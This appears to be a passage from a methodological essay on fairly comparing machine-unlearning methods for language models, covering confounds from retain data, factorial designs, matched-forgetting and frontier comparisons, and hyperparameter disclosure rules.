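DRA, the adversarial training method that uses internal states from an image generator, cannot run without some network to supply them. Its developers could object that the generator is part of the method and that separating the two makes no sense. Researchers who design a retain set or a preservation list along with a loss could make the same objection.

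The objection has some merit, because needing data is itself a property of a method. *CURaTE* argues that collecting a retain set delays the removal of unwanted content from a deployed model, so a method that doesn't need one may be preferable even if it scores slightly lower. *CALIBURN* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that works without retain data. Its results table marks the competing methods that use retain data, and the paper claims the best balance of forgetting and usefulness only among training methods that don't use it.

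Most auxiliary data can be used with more than one objective. For example, anyone can train a model with an older loss on a new retain set. If users of the older method could adopt the new data with no extra effort, a test of the new loss should train both methods on that data.

### Three questions

Comparisons of safety methods can answer three different questions, and each needs its own design.

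| Question | Design | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which full package works better? | Run each method with its developers' own data and settings, and count the cost of both | A company that will use released code as it is |
| Which objective works better with the rest equal? | Run every objective with every set of auxiliary data | Researchers deciding which loss to build on |
| Which method does best when each is well tuned? | Give all methods the same data and search each one's settings thoroughly | A developer who can afford a long search |

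A method's ranking can depend on whether a study tests each method together with its given settings or compares the best score each can reach with tuning. A loss function that needs careful tuning may do badly in the first comparison and still get the best score after a long search over settings. Using identical settings for every method can also put one of them at a disadvantage.

### A two-by-two example

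Suppose method A is an older loss that researchers usually train on retain set a, while method B is a new loss whose developers also built retain set b. All four combinations produce these invented retention scores:

| | Retain set a | Retain set b |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 68 |
| Method B | 62 | 71 |

A paper that compares A on its usual data with B on the new data reports a headline gap of 11 points. To divide the gap, one can move from 60 to 71 in two steps. Changing the method first adds 2 points and changing the data then adds 9. Changing the data first adds 8 points and changing the method then adds 3. The method's share is therefore 2 or 3 points, depending on the order. Averaging over both orders gives

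$$\text{method}=\tfrac12\big[(62-60)+(71-68)\big]=2.5,\qquad \text{data}=\tfrac12\big[(68-60)+(71-62)\big]=8.5$$

The order matters because of an interaction, meaning that the benefit of one change depends on the other. B gains 3 points from the new data (71 − 68) and A gains 2 (62 − 60), so the interaction is 1 point. The average splits that point equally between the method and the data.

This design needs four sets of runs instead of two. With k differences between the packages, it needs 2ᵏ, so separating the loss, the retain set and the learning rate would take eight. The extra runs make the estimate of the method's average effect more precise. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 1 point, that estimate also has a standard error of 1 point, compared with 1.4 for the difference between any two scores. The interaction has a standard error of 2 points, so an interaction of 1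 point could easily be due to chance.

### Swapping auxiliary data

Li and colleagues used this two-by-two design when they ran both retain sets, Wikipedia text and neighbour questions, with both retain losses, likelihood and KL. The likelihood loss with Wikipedia text scored 0.564 on neighbours, and the KL loss with neighbour questions scored 0.616. On average, the loss accounts for 0.035 of the 0.051 difference and the data for 0.016. But the KL loss also weakened forgetting. The score on the people to forget, where lower is better, was 0.483 for the first combination and 0.541 for the second. Part of the gain attributed to the loss may therefore come from the model changing less overall.

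Interactions can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 little-known people. They tested three losses with retain sets of direct neighbours (such as facts about a person's birthplace), indirect neighbours (people in the same profession) and a balanced mix. Each table cell gives the forgetting score, then the usefulness score, and higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.30 and 0.73.

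| Loss | Direct neighbours | Indirect neighbours | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.55 |
| DPO | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.74 |

NPO produced more forgetting than DPO with direct neighbours but less with indirect ones. A comparison of NPO with direct neighbours against DPO with indirect ones would have shown a tie at 0.71. The average split would then attribute almost no effect to either the loss or the data, although changing only one of them moves the score by 0.11 to 0.14. With an interaction this large, the four separate scores are more informative than the average.

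Swapping the data can also unintentionally change the amount of training. Bushipaka and colleagues trained for four passes through each retain set, repeating the forget questions as needed. The set with indirect neighbours has 1,437 questions and the set with direct neighbours has 657, so training on the indirect set lasted more than twice as long. DPO's better forgetting with indirect neighbours may come partly from the extra training.

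Their comparison of sampling schemes supports this suspicion. After four epochs, DPO reached a forgetting score of 0.36 with a simple scheme that pairs each forget question with one retain question per epoch, and 0.82 with their own scheme, which goes through the whole retain set. But the simple scheme uses 98 pairs per epoch and the new one about 1,800. When they ran the simple scheme for 100 epochs, it scored 0.79, with almost the same usefulness as the new scheme. The difference in training length therefore explains most of the gap at four epochs.

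Swapping the data can also test how much a method depends on ideal data. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) replaced the usual retain data with questions from a single subject, such as social science, for every method. Most of the older methods lost about 0.15 in accuracy on the tasks to retain, while the paper's own method mostly kept its accuracy. This difference would matter to a developer who cannot get data close to what the model should keep, even if all the methods performed equally well with ideal data.

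### Matching forgetting before comparing retention

Li and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because the models differed in both forgetting and retention. One remedy is to tune every method until they all forget equally well, and then compare retention. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*.

SAGO changes how training combines the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. For each weight, it uses the forget gradient if the two gradients have the same sign, and the retain gradient otherwise. For example, if the forget gradient for two weights is (3, −1) and the retain gradient is (1, 2), SAGO uses (3, 2). An older technique, PCGrad, removes the part of the forget gradient that directly opposes the retain gradient, then adds the rest to the retain gradient.

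Xiao and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using WikiText as the retain set. Each cell below shows accuracy on hazardous questions, where guessing would score 25%, followed by accuracy on MMLU. The original model scored 64.4% on the hazardous questions and 59.8% on MMLU.

| Forget loss, with a likelihood retain loss | Gradients simply added | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
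| Gradient ascent (GradDiff) | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |

The large gains over simple addition, 18 to 31 points on MMLU, may partly reflect when each run stopped. Accuracy on hazardous questions cannot fall much below 25%, however badly training damages the model, so methods matched at that score may have forgotten very different amounts. The comparison favours whichever method stopped soonest after reaching this floor. GradDiff with simple addition scored about 25% on both the hazardous questions and MMLU, so it had lost its general knowledge too. A gentler run might have reached the same score on hazardous questions and kept much more of that knowledge. Matching the methods at 30% or 35% would avoid the problem.

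Xiao and colleagues may not have tuned simple addition to perform its best either. They varied the weights on the two losses between 0.1 and 1.0 "when necessary" to match the baseline's forgetting, which suggests they adjusted other methods to the baseline instead of looking for the baseline settings that preserve the most.

SAGO's lead over PCGrad is much smaller, at 0.4 to 1.2 points of MMLU across biology and cybersecurity. In five of the six comparisons, SAGO had both lower accuracy on hazardous questions and higher accuracy on MMLU, so its advantage there does not depend on exact matching. The size of that advantage is uncertain, though, because MMLU accuracy varied by 3.7 points when Ling and colleagues unlearned the same model with different subsets of WikiText. The advantage is clearer on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, where SAGO's retention score was 3.4 to 13.3 points above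 PCGrad's. In two of those three comparisons, however, SAGO also forgot slightly less.

Methods matched on forgetting can still differ in other confounding ways. Xiao and colleagues compared SAGO with *GRU* (2025), which applies PCGrad to all the model's weights at once. Accuracy on hazardous biology was nearly equal, at 26.0% for SAGO and 26.2% for GRU, while MMLU accuracy was 54.1% for SAGO and 42.1% for GRU. But the two versions used different forget losses, GradDiff's for SAGO and NPO for GRU. Whole-model PCGrad with GradDiff's loss scored 51.0% on MMLU, so about 9 of the 12 points seem to come from the forget loss or other settings. Applying PCGrad separately to each part of the model added 2.0 points, and SAGO added the last 1.1.

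### Matching retention instead

Researchers can also match retention and compare forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, argue that tuning is a poor way to do this, because models often fail to reach the desired level even after an intensive search. They mix the weights of the original model θ₀ and the unlearned model θ:

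$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

They then choose the largest α that keeps a fixed share of the original retention score. This requires no retraining, so it takes far less compute than another search.

On TOFU with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the older methods did well under this test. GradDiff left the least memorised text when the model had to forget 1% or 10% of the data, and KL Min left the least when it had to forget 5%. In the 10% task, extraction strength on the forgotten answers fell from 0.83 before unlearning to 0.10 with GradDiff and 0.37 with NPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that well-tuned older methods can outperform many advanced ones.

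The matching was approximate, with models in the 10% task keeping between 85% and 95% of their original retention score. Mixing in the original weights may also suit some methods better than others. RMU still had an extraction strength of 0.75 after mixing, although it came close to the top in Yüce and colleagues' later comparison. Mixing may undo RMU's changes more easily than GradDiff's. The ranking can also depend on the level of retention, so *GRU* repeats its comparison at 85%, 90% and 95%, and reports the same advantage at all three.

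### Reporting the whole frontier

Comparing methods at a single matched level doesn't show how they compare at other levels. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) reported every configuration they tried instead of picking one per method. Each method's Pareto frontier consists of the configurations that no other configuration of that method beats on both forgetting and usefulness.

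PINT trains the model so that its internal state before each word it is meant to forget carries as little information as possible about that word. PINT was compared with six older methods on eight benchmarks. The search covered about 2,400 configurations and took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 50 minutes each.

To summarise a frontier, they rescaled forgetting so that 0 is the original model and 1 is the target, such as guessing or the level of a retrained model. If u(f) is the best share of usefulness a method keeps while forgetting at least f, the summary is the area

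$$A=\int_0^1 u(f)\,df$$

A method that reaches the target without any loss scores 1. PINT averaged 0.95, and no older method averaged more than 0.90. On six of the eight benchmarks, PINT was best or within 1% of the best.

The area gives every level of forgetting equal weight, which may not suit a particular user. Suppose one method keeps all of the model's usefulness up to halfway and 60% from there to the target, while another keeps 80% throughout. Both have an area of 0.8, but a developer who has to reach the target should choose the second.

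A frontier also improves with more searching, because the best of many trials beats the best of a few. Shkabrii and colleagues widened the ranges for each method until its runs covered everything from almost no change to the target. They give the number of runs per method for only one benchmark, which tests whether a model still bears traces of random noise added to some of its training texts. Each method had nine runs there, so the other seven benchmarks must average nearly 50 configurations per method. PINT's largest lead came on the nine-run benchmark, where it made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with 63% for the best older method. The gap is wide, but a larger search could narrow it.

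On TOFU, the search covered RMU at layers 6, 7, 11 and 15 but not at layer 4, which Yüce and colleagues had found best. All runs on a benchmark also shared one random seed, so some points on each frontier may be there by chance.

On the WMDP benchmarks, PINT and RMU updated only selected weights in three layers, while the other methods updated the whole model. Restricting the update may itself protect general knowledge. Comparing PINT with RMU is therefore a better test of PINT's loss function than comparing it with NPO or GradDiff.

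The choice of measures can affect a comparison as much as the search over settings. For a set of news articles, Shkabrii and colleagues measured forgetting both by questions about the facts and by whether the model could repeat the text. When they used the questions, every method reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third before the model forgot as much as a retrained one. When they tested whether the model could repeat the text, PINT reached that level of forgetting with 91% of usefulness intact, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU.

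On TOFU, NPO and UNDIAL scored higher than the original model on usefulness because they trained on retain answers that are also in the test. Shkabrii and colleagues capped usefulness at 100% when calculating the area. The cap removes the excess, but gains from training on the test answers can still hide damage elsewhere.

A narrower experiment gives clearer evidence about PINT's objective. Shkabrii and colleagues invented 1,024 people, each with an occupation and a university major, and trained the model to forget some people's occupations but keep their majors. PINT and RMU both reduced accuracy on occupations to about the level of guessing. Accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 97% with PINT and to 19% with RMU, even with RMU's layer and other settings tuned. The researchers had predicted this difference from the losses, since RMU pushes all forgotten text towards one internal state and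 PINT does not. The test favours methods with the property PINT's developers wanted, so it provides little evidence about which method is better overall.

### Fixing the selection score in advance

Most users eventually have to choose one model from the frontier, and the score used to choose it can change how methods rank. In OpenUnlearning, GradDiff ranked first or last depending on whether the score included privacy. If researchers choose the score after seeing the results, they can pick one that favours their method. Committing to a score beforehand prevents this and needs no extra computing.

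NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, already asks whether a proposed competition has unambiguous held-out parts and ranking rules, including rules for ties. It also asks about safeguards against overfitting and gaming.

A published rule for choosing configurations helps even if it was not preregistered. Shkabrii and colleagues needed one configuration per method to test for hidden information, and they chose the one whose forgetting was closest to a retrained model's. Readers can check that choice, although a developer without a retrained model could not use the same rule.

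A score fixed in advance can still be a bad one, as extraction strength sometimes was in Yüce and colleagues' search. Before fixing the score, researchers may also have learned from pilot experiments which one their method does well on.

### Disclosure rules

Some conferences ask for part of the information readers need to judge a comparison. IJCAI, an international AI conference, asks in its 2026 checklist whether a paper gives "the number and range of values tried" for each hyperparameter and the criterion for selecting the final setting. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* had the same item in 2023. Both conferences also ask for the final hyperparameters of every model or algorithm in the experiments.

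The item about values tried has three gaps:

- It does not mention the older methods, so authors could answer yes after describing only the search for their own.
- The number of values per setting does not give the number of trials. Three settings with five values each could mean 15 runs or 125.
- A retain set is not a hyperparameter, so authors could answer yes without saying where theirs came from.

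Authors fill in the AAAI checklist themselves and may answer "partial" or "no", so a completed checklist does not guarantee that the information is in the paper.

Published papers appear to disclose their settings unevenly. Chew and colleagues had to look in released code for the settings of some multimodal benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues give the range of their loss weights but don't make clear which methods they retuned. Even *Forget What Comes Next*, which describes its search in detail, gives the number of runs per method for only one of eight benchmarks. The configuration files for its experiments are public, so readers can look up settings that the text leaves out.
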